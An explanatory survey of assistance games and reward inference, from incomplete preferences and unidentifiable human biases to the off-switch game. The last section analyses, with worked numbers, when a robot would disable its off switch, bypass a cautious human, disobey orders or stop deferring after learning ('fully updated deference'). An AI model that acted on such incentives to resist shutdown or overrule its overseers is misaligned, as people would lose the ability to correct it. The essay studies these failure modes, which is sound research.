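Even at a single moment, a person may have no reward function. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her aging parents and one far away doing work she has always wanted to do. She doesn't prefer either job. She also isn't indifferent between them, because if she were, a slightly higher salary at one would settle the matter, and it doesn't. Her preferences are *incomplete*: for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. This is probably because the values involved are *incommensurable*, meaning that she has no common scale on which to weigh family against work. A single reward function can't represent her preferences, because it assigns each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

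*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls approaches "preferentist" if they treat preferences as an adequate account of human values, and it includes inverse reinforcement learning among them. The paper argues that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, which a reward function leaves out. It concludes that learning a reward is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Choosing between soup and salad is probably such a task, but choosing between the two jobs may not be.

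A robot can still help her. Suppose the nearby job scores 9 for family and 4 for work, and the distant one scores 5 and 8. If the robot finds a way for her to take the distant job and visit home more often, raising its family score to 6, it can discard the original version, which is worse for family and no better for work. It should then show her the two remaining options, explain what she would give up with each, and leave the decision to her.

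Forcing her to choose gives a false picture of her preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models a person who resolves such a conflict by giving one value a weight w and the other 1 − w, where w varies a little each time she is asked. If w is the weight on family, the nearby job is worth 9w + 4(1 − w) to her, and the original distant job is worth 5w + 8(1 − w). She chooses the nearby job whenever w is above one half. If w averages 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.05, she chooses it about 84% of the time. A robot that assumes she has a single reward would conclude that she prefers the nearby job and makes a mistake the other 16% of the time. None of her choices are mistakes, but the robot now has a reason to overrule her, and this also affects whether it would let her switch it off.

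The paper points out that developers usually collect preference data for language models in this way, by asking people which of two answers is better and not letting them say that they can't compare the two. It proposes letting people pick both. In one simulated example, a learning algorithm recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices, up to a change of scale that didn't affect the choices.

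The "non-Archimedean" preferences in the title are a separate case. The person can rank all the options, but one concern takes absolute priority over another. The robot compares options on the first concern and uses the second only to break ties, so no gain on the second can make up for any loss on the first. The paper recommends this ordering for the instruction to shut down, where it is fairly clear what counts as obeying, but it works badly for most values. The paper notes that a strict rule against killing might forbid a robot to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of killing someone.

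*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no fixed formal description of values can keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. One reason it gives is that data about what people do can't establish what they ought to value. The other is that human values are plural, so no consistent formal object captures them completely. The paper objects to closing a specification to revision, not to writing one, and it does not object to RLHF for AI systems used as tools. An assistance game is partly open to revision, because the robot keeps updating its belief about θ but can't add a value that its designers left out of Θ.

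### What a larger θ costs

Defenders of the game can reply that θ can encode nearly anything, so it may be as complicated as the human is.

If the human is still learning, the hidden state can include both θ and what she has learned so far. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP, but it needs a belief about her beliefs as well as about her reward. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* sets up this POMDP for very simple games, but even there it trains a neural network instead of tracking those beliefs explicitly.

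A fixed reward can also represent changing tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen a rule U for scoring whole histories, including every θ along the way, an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward has the same optimal policies. The construction treats the entire history as the current state and gives U as the reward at the end. In this formal sense a fixed reward always exists. But Bob's two states of mind produce 2⁵⁰ possible histories after 50 steps, about a million billion. Some rules need less information. For instance, rating each step by Bob's tastes at that moment requires only his current θ.

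The larger problem is that someone has to choose U, which is the thing in dispute. The robot could treat U as unknown too and learn it from Bob, but it would have to ask one version of Bob or the other. Adding θ to the state doesn't avoid the choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that doing so either adopts the moment-by-moment rule without defending it or leaves the choice of U open.

For incomplete preferences, θ can stand for several utility functions. J then becomes a list of numbers, one for each utility, and there may be many joint plans that no other plan beats on every utility. "The optimal joint policy" no longer identifies a single plan, and the robot may have no single best response to what the human does. The robot also has more to learn, so it will probably have to consult her more often. The game can therefore describe all three kinds of human, but its solutions relied on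 having a single number to maximize.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose changing the target rather than enlarging θ. In their proposal, a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people affected should negotiate those standards. The standards could cover what the model of Bob and Diana leaves out, perhaps that a trainer may nudge a client who hired it for that purpose and that a news feed must not radicalize its readers. Somebody would still have to settle disagreements about the standards. A good assistant would also still need to find out which dinner the woman wants, and an assistance game could remain useful for that narrower job.

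### Helping without inferring a reward

A robot might also help someone without estimating what she wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains it to increase her *empowerment*, which is roughly how much her actions determine what happens next. Empowerment can be measured in bits. If soup and salad are equally likely and her next action decides between them, that action carries one bit of information about the outcome, but it would carry none if the robot had already ruled out salad.

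The training method records episodes in which the human and robot act together, and learns to represent states and actions as vectors. The robot's reward is

r = (φ(s, aᴿ, aᴴ) − φ′(s, aᴿ))ᵀ ψ(g)

where g is a possible future state and ψ(g) is its vector. The product of φ and ψ(g) is high when g tends to follow from state s and both players' actions. The product of φ′ and ψ(g) makes the same prediction from the robot's action alone. The difference is large when her action made g more likely than the robot's action alone would suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the robot to bring about situations in which what she does makes a difference.

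This objective avoids several of the problems above. The robot gains nothing by making Bob easier to please, because his satisfaction isn't part of its reward. It doesn't have to weigh family against work, since it can try to keep both jobs available. But it may hold back when it should act. If a woman wants soup, the robot should purée the tomatoes, but doing so rules out salad. Options also count toward the reward whether or not they are worth having. And because the measure depends on how varied her behavior is, a robot could conceivably score better by keeping her undecided.

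*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to coding assistants. It fine-tuned language models on 4,138 examples drawn from submissions to Codeforces, a programming-contest website, and tested them with another language model playing the human programmer. With each of three assistant models, the simulated programmer solved 17% to 18% of problems on the first attempt, more than with any baseline. This is evidence that an assistant can be useful without inferring a goal. But the simulated programmer had a fixed goal, to write a working program, so the experiment doesn't show how well empowerment serves people whose goals are changing or in conflict.

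## Can a robot tell what people want from how they err?

A robot that does estimate a reward needs a model of how that reward leads to behavior. Estimating the reward is hard even when a person repeats a single choice. Suppose a woman picks tea over coffee 73% of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, she picks tea with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)), where d is how much more reward tea gives her. From her choices, the robot can infer only that β·d is about 1. She may be a careless chooser (β = 1) who likes tea better by 1, or a careful chooser (β = 5) who likes it better by only 0.2. Watching her for more mornings would make the 73% more precise, but the robot still couldn't separate β from d.

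A robot that only has to bring her a drink doesn't need to separate them, but a robot that weighs one preference against another might. Say she also picks a window table over a corner table 73% of the time. If her β is the same for both choices, the two preferences are equally strong. But if she is careful about drinks (β = 5) and careless about tables (β = 0.5), tea is worth an extra 0.2 to her and the window an extra 2. She would then much prefer a café with coffee and a window table to one with tea and a corner table. A robot that assumed a single β would rate the two cafés equally.

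She might also like coffee better by 1 and have β = −1, which means she tends to pick whichever drink she likes less. This sounds absurd, but it fits the data exactly, so the robot needs a reason beyond the data to reject it.

### Does she like cold tea?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her *planner*, a function that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. The robot observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). They assume the robot knows π perfectly, to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of the problem.

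Suppose the woman makes tea every morning, gets distracted, and drinks it cold. Most people would say that she likes hot tea and is forgetful. But other pairs produce exactly the same behavior:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π for every reward function | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action that π takes, 0 for any other | She is fully rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
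| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action that π takes, 0 for any other | She is fully anti-rational and hates everything she does |
| Treats any reward as the forgetful planner would treat its negative | The negative of her sensible reward | She dislikes hot tea, and errs in a way that makes her seem to like it |

The first three constructions work for any policy, and a planner that ignores its input can be paired with any reward function, so behavior alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function. A policy's losses under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of the two losses must be at least half that gap.

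This ambiguity is worse than the degeneracy that Ng and Russell found in IRL, because a robot can reduce that degeneracy by watching a rational person in different situations. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the robot creates those situations itself. In one example, it decides which doors in a maze to unlock, then watches which way the human goes. If she responds optimally, each new maze can eliminate reward functions that fit her path through the earlier ones. But this works only because the robot assumes a particular planner. If the planner is unknown, the woman who wants nothing can take the same path through every maze as the sensible woman.

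Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π. The first three pairs in the table add only a line or two of code to π, so they are close to this minimum. The fourth adds two minus signs to the sensible pair, so the two are about equally complex, and we can't use simplicity to distinguish liking hot tea from disliking it.

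These results hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a realistic planner needs a lot of detail. For example, it has to include the fact that thinking about irrelevant digits changes how much people will pay, an effect that seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, and sometimes change their minds. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because a tie between the sensible pair and its negative is enough to leave the robot unable to choose between them.

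Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how they plan that it can't learn by observing them. People presumably share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

### Three modest assumptions

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) suggest such assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. One is that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough alone, because she could be anti-rational in all of them, so they also assume either that she is close to optimal or that the robot already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

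Assuming the woman is close to optimal rules out that she is anti-rational, but not that she is fully rational and wants to do exactly what she does, since she would then be perfectly optimal. Ruling that out also requires restricting the reward. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, rewards depend on where the person is and not on which move she makes, so the robot can't conclude that she enjoys each move for its own sake.

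The robot can solve the tea problem if it already knows some of her rewards. Suppose it knows that a full cup is worth 2 more to her than a half-full one, and she takes the full cup 88% of the time. Then β·2 is about 2, so β is about 1. If she chooses drinks as carefully as cups, tea is worth about 1 more to her than coffee. But someone has to tell the robot how much more a full cup is worth, and the robot has to assume that β is the same for cups and drinks.

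Armstrong and Mindermann would accept all this, since they wanted to find a minimal set of assumptions, not eliminate assumptions altogether. The practical question is how wrong the assumptions can be before the robot's conclusions become useless.

### Slightly wrong models

Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A robot that instead assumes she overvalues short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

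Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which wrong assumptions about human behavior are harmless. They assume unlimited data and count an assumption as harmless if the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order. A robot that wrongly assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of meeting either standard. A robot that wrongly assumes Boltzmann rationality still finds the best policies if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The forgetful tea drinker fails this condition because her most common behavior is a mistake.

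The Boltzmann robot gets the full ranking right only if its sole mistake is the value of β. A wrong β scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so it did no harm when the woman chose drinks and tables with equal care. But in the soup-or-salad kitchen, robots that assumed different values of β acted differently. They had seen only one action, and their designer had fixed the rewards at 1 and 0, so they couldn't rescale the rewards to compensate.

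Mistakes about the discount factor γ, or about how actions change the world, can alter even which policies are best. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), by Skalse and Abate, proves that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, as they had presumed in 2022. The paper measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies identically. Any error in γ, however small, can lead to a reward at least 0.5 away from the correct one, a distance that Skalse and Abate consider very large.

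For example, a woman with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 chooses between a scenic route and a direct one, and the scenic route is worth 0.5 more to her. The robot thinks her γ is 0.91. A false reward function could add a penalty of 91 for entering the scenic route and a bonus of 100 one step later. At γ = 0.91, the bonus is worth 91 when she enters, so the two cancel, and the robot finds that this reward function explains her choices perfectly. At her real γ, the bonus is worth only 90, so the scenic route comes out at 0.5 − 91 + 90 = −0.5, and the robot has her preference backwards. If its error in γ were only 0.0001, a bonus of 10,000 with a matching penalty would also reverse her preference.

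Few people would find such a reward plausible, and a robot that considered huge offsetting rewards unlikely would avoid this mistake. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may help, as long as the true reward is not excluded. Their theorems show that IRL needs such restrictions, but they do not show that it usually fails.

### A worst case and a milder one

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they too begin with a worst case. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any data and any model of the human, there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

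In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a higher θ makes higher numbers more rewarding. A robot that sees her pick 0.9 concludes that θ is near 1. But people with θ below 0.001 might have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behavior, yet it makes a θ near 0 the best explanation of her choice. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to affect exactly the numbers that the robot observes.

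Their milder case assumes that the probabilities of her actions are *strongly log-concave* in θ. Roughly, this means that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again as θ rises further. The expected error then satisfies

E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c)·D

where θ̂ is the robot's estimate and c measures how sharply the evidence singles out one θ. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, between her real choices and the predicted ones, averaged over the states she visits. Halving D halves the bound, so work on better human models pays off steadily.

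Hong and colleagues also bound D by the error in γ. Their result seems to contradict Skalse and Abate's, but the two rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that only one θ fits the data best, which excludes rewards like the charge and refund. They also measure error by the distance between parameters, which Skalse and Abate say can be misleading. For example, a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank all policies in opposite orders. Multiplying a reward by a thousand also moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies.

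The bound for γ can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound allows D to be as large as 4.4. Even a model in which she chooses at random would have a D of at most 0.7.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident in their control over events, and found that small errors in the robot's model of a person led to small errors in the reward it inferred. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the robot's model from near-perfect play toward the players' actual behavior, its estimate of the pad's location improved steadily. In all these tests, however, the robot had to infer only one number, such as the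 location of the pad or the value of a goal, so the ambiguities that worry Skalse and Abate were unlikely to arise.

### Errors that reveal preferences

Human error can even help the robot learn what a person wants, if the robot knows how the person errs. A perfectly rational woman who prefers tea picks it every time, whether it is better by 0.1 or by 10. A Boltzmann-rational woman with a known β of 1 picks it 52% of the time if it is better by 0.1 and almost always if it is better by 10, so a robot that watches for long enough can tell how strongly she prefers tea. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that in some problems rational behavior carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann-rational behavior identifies it completely.

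The same effect appeared with other biases. In a driving simulation, a car must merge into a lane, and the robot tries to work out which of four reward functions the driver has. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two other cars whatever her reward function is. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead does the same if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she tries to overtake by going off the road. Identifying one of four reward functions takes 2 bits of information. The robot got 1.0 bit from the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.8 from the one who planned five, and less than 0.01 from the one who planned seven.

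Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems. With enough data and at the right strength, seven of them could make behavior more informative than rational behavior. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

All this requires the robot to know the bias. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see the larger one farther away, and a robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the large reward isn't much better. The robot often did much better than this when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it modeled short-sightedness as steep discounting but the person had a short planning horizon. The people in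 these tests were all simulated, each with a single bias, whereas real people have a mixture of biases that nobody has fully described.

### Three mugs of coffee

The Boltzmann model counts duplicates as separate options, a flaw unrelated to the many biases psychologists have listed. Suppose a woman likes tea and coffee equally, so she picks each half the time. Someone then pours the coffee into three identical mugs. The model treats the tea and the three mugs of coffee as four equally good options and predicts that she will pick tea only 25% of the time. If she still picks it half the time, the robot infers that exp(β·d) = 3, so β·d is about 1.1. That is a slightly stronger preference for tea than it inferred for the woman who picked tea 73% of the time, even though this woman has no preference.

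Robots encounter this problem constantly, because there are usually countless near-identical ways to walk around a table or move an arm. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, propose dividing the weight of each option by how many similar options there are:

P(x) ∝ exp(β·R(x)) / Σₓ′ s(x, x′)

Here s(x, x′) is the similarity between options x and x′, and the sum runs over all the options, including x. If identical mugs have a similarity of 1 and tea and coffee have a similarity of 0, tea keeps its full weight and each mug of coffee gets a third. The predicted probability of tea is then one half again. The similarity between two movements decreases smoothly as their features become more different.

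Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking people online to choose a route around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group had two extra routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the new model predicted 47.5%. In fact, 41% went left, which was significantly different from the Boltzmann model's prediction but not from the new model's. This group had only 37 people, so the new model could still be somewhat off.

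The repair depends on the designer's choice of features, since two routes with similar features may look different to a person. It also had mixed results in a test where 12 people guided a real robot arm to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. A robot can't consider every possible movement, so it compares the demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. With one demonstration and a small sample, the new model's conclusions generally depended less on which alternatives were drawn. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model's conclusions depended less on the sample. The researchers didn't know the participants' true rewards, so they could measure only how consistent the conclusions were, not how accurate.

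### Learning the errors from data

A robot could try to learn the planner instead of being given a hand-written list of biases. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from 8,000 demonstrations by simulated people on small maps. Some of the simulated people planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version. One method first learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. Another started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. The table gives the reward the robot earned by acting on what it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

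| How the robot models the person | Perfect planner | Boltzmann-noisy planner | Average of all 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87 | 9 | 67 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 74 | 91 | 80 |
| Network, learns from known rewards | 87 | 91 | 90 |
| Network, learns from a near-optimal start | 89 | 91 | 86 |
| Network, learns without that start | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-perfect planning | 98 | 9 | 72 |

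On average, both successful learning methods beat both fixed assumptions, but Shah and colleagues were disappointed because the network plans only approximately. With a perfect planner, it lost about ten points compared with an exact calculation, which in many cases was more than it gained by learning the biases. Their view seems too pessimistic. The exact calculation did very well with noise-free people, even biased ones, but it did very badly with some noisy ones, and on average it did worse than learning. A designer who doesn't know how noisy people are would do better to learn the planner.

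The method without the near-optimal start shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. It predicted what people would do on new maps better than any other method tested, with 72% accuracy for the perfect planner, compared with 64% when it had the near-optimal start. Yet the rewards it inferred led to only 3% of the possible reward, compared with 89% with the near-optimal start. It had found a planner and a reward that together reproduced the behavior, but nothing in the data favored the right pair. Milli and Dragan had already shown, with a nine-observation example, that better predictions can come with worse inferences.

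To apply the more successful methods to real people, researchers would need either tasks where they already know what the person wants or confidence that the person plans nearly optimally. Tasks with known goals are easiest to arrange in games and laboratory experiments, where researchers set the reward. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks, so a model of how someone plans in a game may not explain her mistakes elsewhere, such as letting her tea go cold.

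## Does uncertainty about the reward make a robot accept being switched off?

A robot that models human error will sometimes have reason to overrule people, and this matters most when they order it to stop. Almost any fixed goal gives a robot a reason to disable its off switch, even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once somebody turns it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that works to maximize a human's reward would leave the switch alone. They proposed keeping the robot unsure what the goal is.

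### Act, wait or switch off

Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out everything in the fridge that looks old. Let U be what this is worth to the woman who owns the fridge. She knows U, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. The payoff is U.
- It can wait, which means telling her the plan and letting her either allow it or press the off switch. The payoff is U if she allows it and 0 if she presses.
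- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she allows the action. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two choices:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

If the human is perfectly rational, she allows the action when its utility to her, U, is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting for her decision yields max(U, 0). Acting without waiting yields U, and the robot switching itself off yields 0, so waiting is never worse than either. This holds for every value of U, so it also holds on average when the robot is uncertain about U.

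Waiting beats acting by the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm if it is, because the human prevents that harm. It beats switching off by the probability that the action is good times the average benefit if it is, because she allows that benefit. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, both amounts are positive and waiting is strictly best. By waiting, the robot learns from her decision whether U is positive, so this is an instance of a standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who uses it well.

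The result depends on the human's decision being linked to U and on the robot being uncertain about U. If the robot were switched off at random, waiting would yield only a fraction of E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. A robot that is sure of U learns nothing by waiting, so it is at best indifferent, and it prefers not to wait if the human might make the wrong choice.

### How much human error the robot tolerates

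Say the robot gives a 75% chance that clearing out the fridge is worth 2 to her and a 25% chance that it is worth −2. Acting earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on average. If she always answers correctly, waiting earns 1.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, in either case, waiting earns

0.75 × 2 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 2 × e = 1.5 − 2e

so waiting pays only while e is below 25%.

Now suppose the robot has watched her for a while and is 95% sure that she wants the fridge cleared. Acting earns 1.8 and waiting earns 1.9 − 2e, so the limit on her error rate e falls to 5%. For any belief q above one half, the limit is 1 − q, so the robot waits when she is less likely to be wrong than it is. A woman who errs one time in ten therefore loses control of the switch once the robot's belief passes 90%, even though her error rate hasn't changed.

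Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyze a version in which serious mistakes are rarer than trivial ones. The human is Boltzmann-rational, so π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), and the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (Their paper defines β the other way round, with 0 for a perfectly rational human.) For a normal distribution, E[U·π(U)] equals μ·E[π(U)] + σ²·E[π′(U)], where π′ is the slope of π. Subtracting the better of μ and 0 gives

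Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

C is the event that the human corrects the robot, that is, overrides what it would have done alone. If μ is positive, she corrects it by pressing the off switch. The second term, |μ|·Pr(C), is the expected loss from corrections if they came at random.

The first term is what the robot gains because the human's answers are not random. The variance σ² measures how much there is to learn about U, and E[π′(U)] measures how strongly her answer depends on U. For a Boltzmann-rational human, E[π′(U)] equals β·E[π(1 − π)], which is small if she answers almost at random (β near 0) or if the robot can nearly always predict her answer (π near 0 or 1).

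The table gives Δ when μ = 1. Where it is negative, the robot acts without asking.

| The human | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| Answers at random (β = 0) | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With β = 1 and σ = 2, for instance, the first term is 0.56 and the second is 0.35. Halving σ cuts the first term to 0.18 and hardly changes the second, so the robot no longer lets the same woman decide.

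Sometimes a robot should not let its user switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should be confident about its task and should not give the toddler an off switch.

A designer can't simply make the robot very unsure of the reward so that it accepts being switched off. In simulations where a robot received a noisy estimate of each customer's tastes, the average payoff was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule implied. Greater uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because it could no longer tell which actions were worth proposing. This loss grew with the number of available actions.

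### Two kinds of mistake

A single error rate treats pressing the switch when the plan is good and failing to press it when the plan is bad as the same mistake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, separate them, and they also drop the normal distribution and the Boltzmann model. For any belief and any pattern of errors, they show that five numbers determine the robot's choice: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g if it is good, the average loss l if it is harmful, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that she answers correctly in those two cases. Waiting then beats acting by

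(1 − p)·r₋·l − p·(1 − r₊)·g

which is the harm she prevents minus the good she blocks. (The paper's main theorem misprints the formula for waiting, but its proof has it right.)

The robot tolerates more human error when the possible loss is larger. At a belief of 95% and a gain of 2, it tolerates an error rate of 5% if the possible loss is 2, and 34% if the loss is 20. This is reassuring because the switch matters most when the harm could be large, but the robot becomes more tolerant only if it knows how large the harm could be.

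Unfortunately, the two error rates can lead the robot to defer to a person who hardly ever switches it off and bypass one who errs on the side of caution. Suppose again that the robot is 95% sure its plan is good, and that the plan would bring a gain or loss of 2. One woman catches every harmful plan but also blocks one good plan in ten. On average she prevents 0.10 of harm and blocks 0.19 of good, so the robot bypasses her. Another woman allows every good plan but catches only one harmful plan in ten. She prevents 0.01 of harm on average and blocks no good, so the robot waits for her decision.

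### What obedience costs

The discussion so far has taken the robot's belief as given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that forms its belief from the human's orders. In each round the human orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates would serve her better. The paper defines the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying.

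If the robot's model of the human is correct, the best robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and the two behave identically only if she is perfectly rational. In the long run, a robot that learns her reward obeys only the orders that are best for her. An erratic human eventually gains more from such a robot because it has more mistakes to correct, but she waits longer for that gain because her orders are poorer evidence of her reward.

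A robot may disobey too often if its model of the human's preferences leaves something out. Suppose a robot knows that its owner cares about clean floors and low electricity bills, but has no way to represent that she also likes quiet evenings. When she orders it to stop vacuuming at nine, the order looks like a mistake. Milli and colleagues simulated rewards that depended on ten features of each action, and gave some robots models with too few features and others models with too many. Robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could get less reward than a robot that always obeyed. Those with extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over an always-obedient robot. A designer who is unsure which features matter should therefore include too many rather than too few.

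Whether a robot obeys also depends on how it infers the reward. A robot can ignore its prior and use the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the reward under which the human's orders were most probable. When she is Boltzmann-rational, this robot obeys her first order if any robot that acts on an estimated reward would. As in Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β only rescales the reward this robot infers, so it doesn't change the robot's actions. A Bayesian robot is optimal when its model is right, but a wrong β changes its actions because β determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to its prior.

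Milli and colleagues use the first of these properties to test the robot's model. During a trial period of ten orders, the robot obeys every order and checks how often it would have obeyed if each order had been its only evidence. With a correct set of features, it should nearly always have obeyed. If not, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying after the trial. In simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But the test detects only orders that no reward in the robot's model can explain, and a wrong model may still explain the human's orders.

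### Fully updated deference

Learning reduces deference in all of these models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) consider this a fundamental objection, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer to people only while it can still learn from them. Once it has learned all it can, it acts on its final beliefs, and nobody can switch it off even if those beliefs are wrong.

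The robot may not even defer in the meantime. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a third condition on the result, along with calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

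The fridge example shows how easily the condition can fail. Suppose the robot can find out for itself whether she wants the food thrown out, perhaps by reading her old messages, but doing so reduces its payoff by c. The robot gets 1.5 − c if it disables the switch, finds out, and acts only if the answer is yes, compared with 1.5 − 2e if it waits. If she errs 5% of the time, the robot prefers to disable the switch whenever c is less than 0.1.

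Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that means to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color and is uncertain only about the color. When people try to shut it down, it asks them what the color is, learns that it is red, and goes ahead. Deferring to them would have helped resolve its uncertainty about the color, but it had no uncertainty about whether to make the paperclips, which was where it was wrong.

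The basic reply is that a robot with correct beliefs doesn't need an off switch. Suppose the robot is justifiably 99.9% sure that the human wants the fridge cleared. If she errs 5% of the time, acting has an expected value of 1.996, while waiting for her decision has an expected value of 1.898. She is therefore better off if the robot acts without asking.

The reply holds only if the 99.9% is accurate. Suppose the robot is that confident but is right only 75% of the time, because its prior or its model of her was wrong. Acting then earns 1 on average and waiting earns 1.4, but the robot does the same calculation as before and bypasses her. It can't tell this case from one in which its confidence is justified, and this is the case for which people want an off switch.

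Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, debated this with Yudkowsky in comments that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior gave every better one a probability of zero, which a designer should never allow. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that delivered 99.9% of the value, he argued, people would be far better off than on their own. He also denied that the robot could escape the game by choosing to "keep observing", because that is another action it can either propose or take without asking. In his view, the robot has the usual reason to ask unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

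Yudkowsky answered that a robot stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, not when it becomes certain, and that it can foresee this point and protect itself beforehand. He thought any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle on an average objective far from what people value. A perfect rule, in his view, would make the robot safe to leave in charge, but the robot still wouldn't accept shutdown.

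Astral Codex Ten concluded that the main question is whether the robot could end up with a wrong and uncorrectable model of what humans want. That seems right, but on the narrower question of the switch, Yudkowsky has the better argument. People want a switch to protect them against errors in the robot's beliefs, but in this game the robot's willingness to leave the switch alone depends on those same beliefs.

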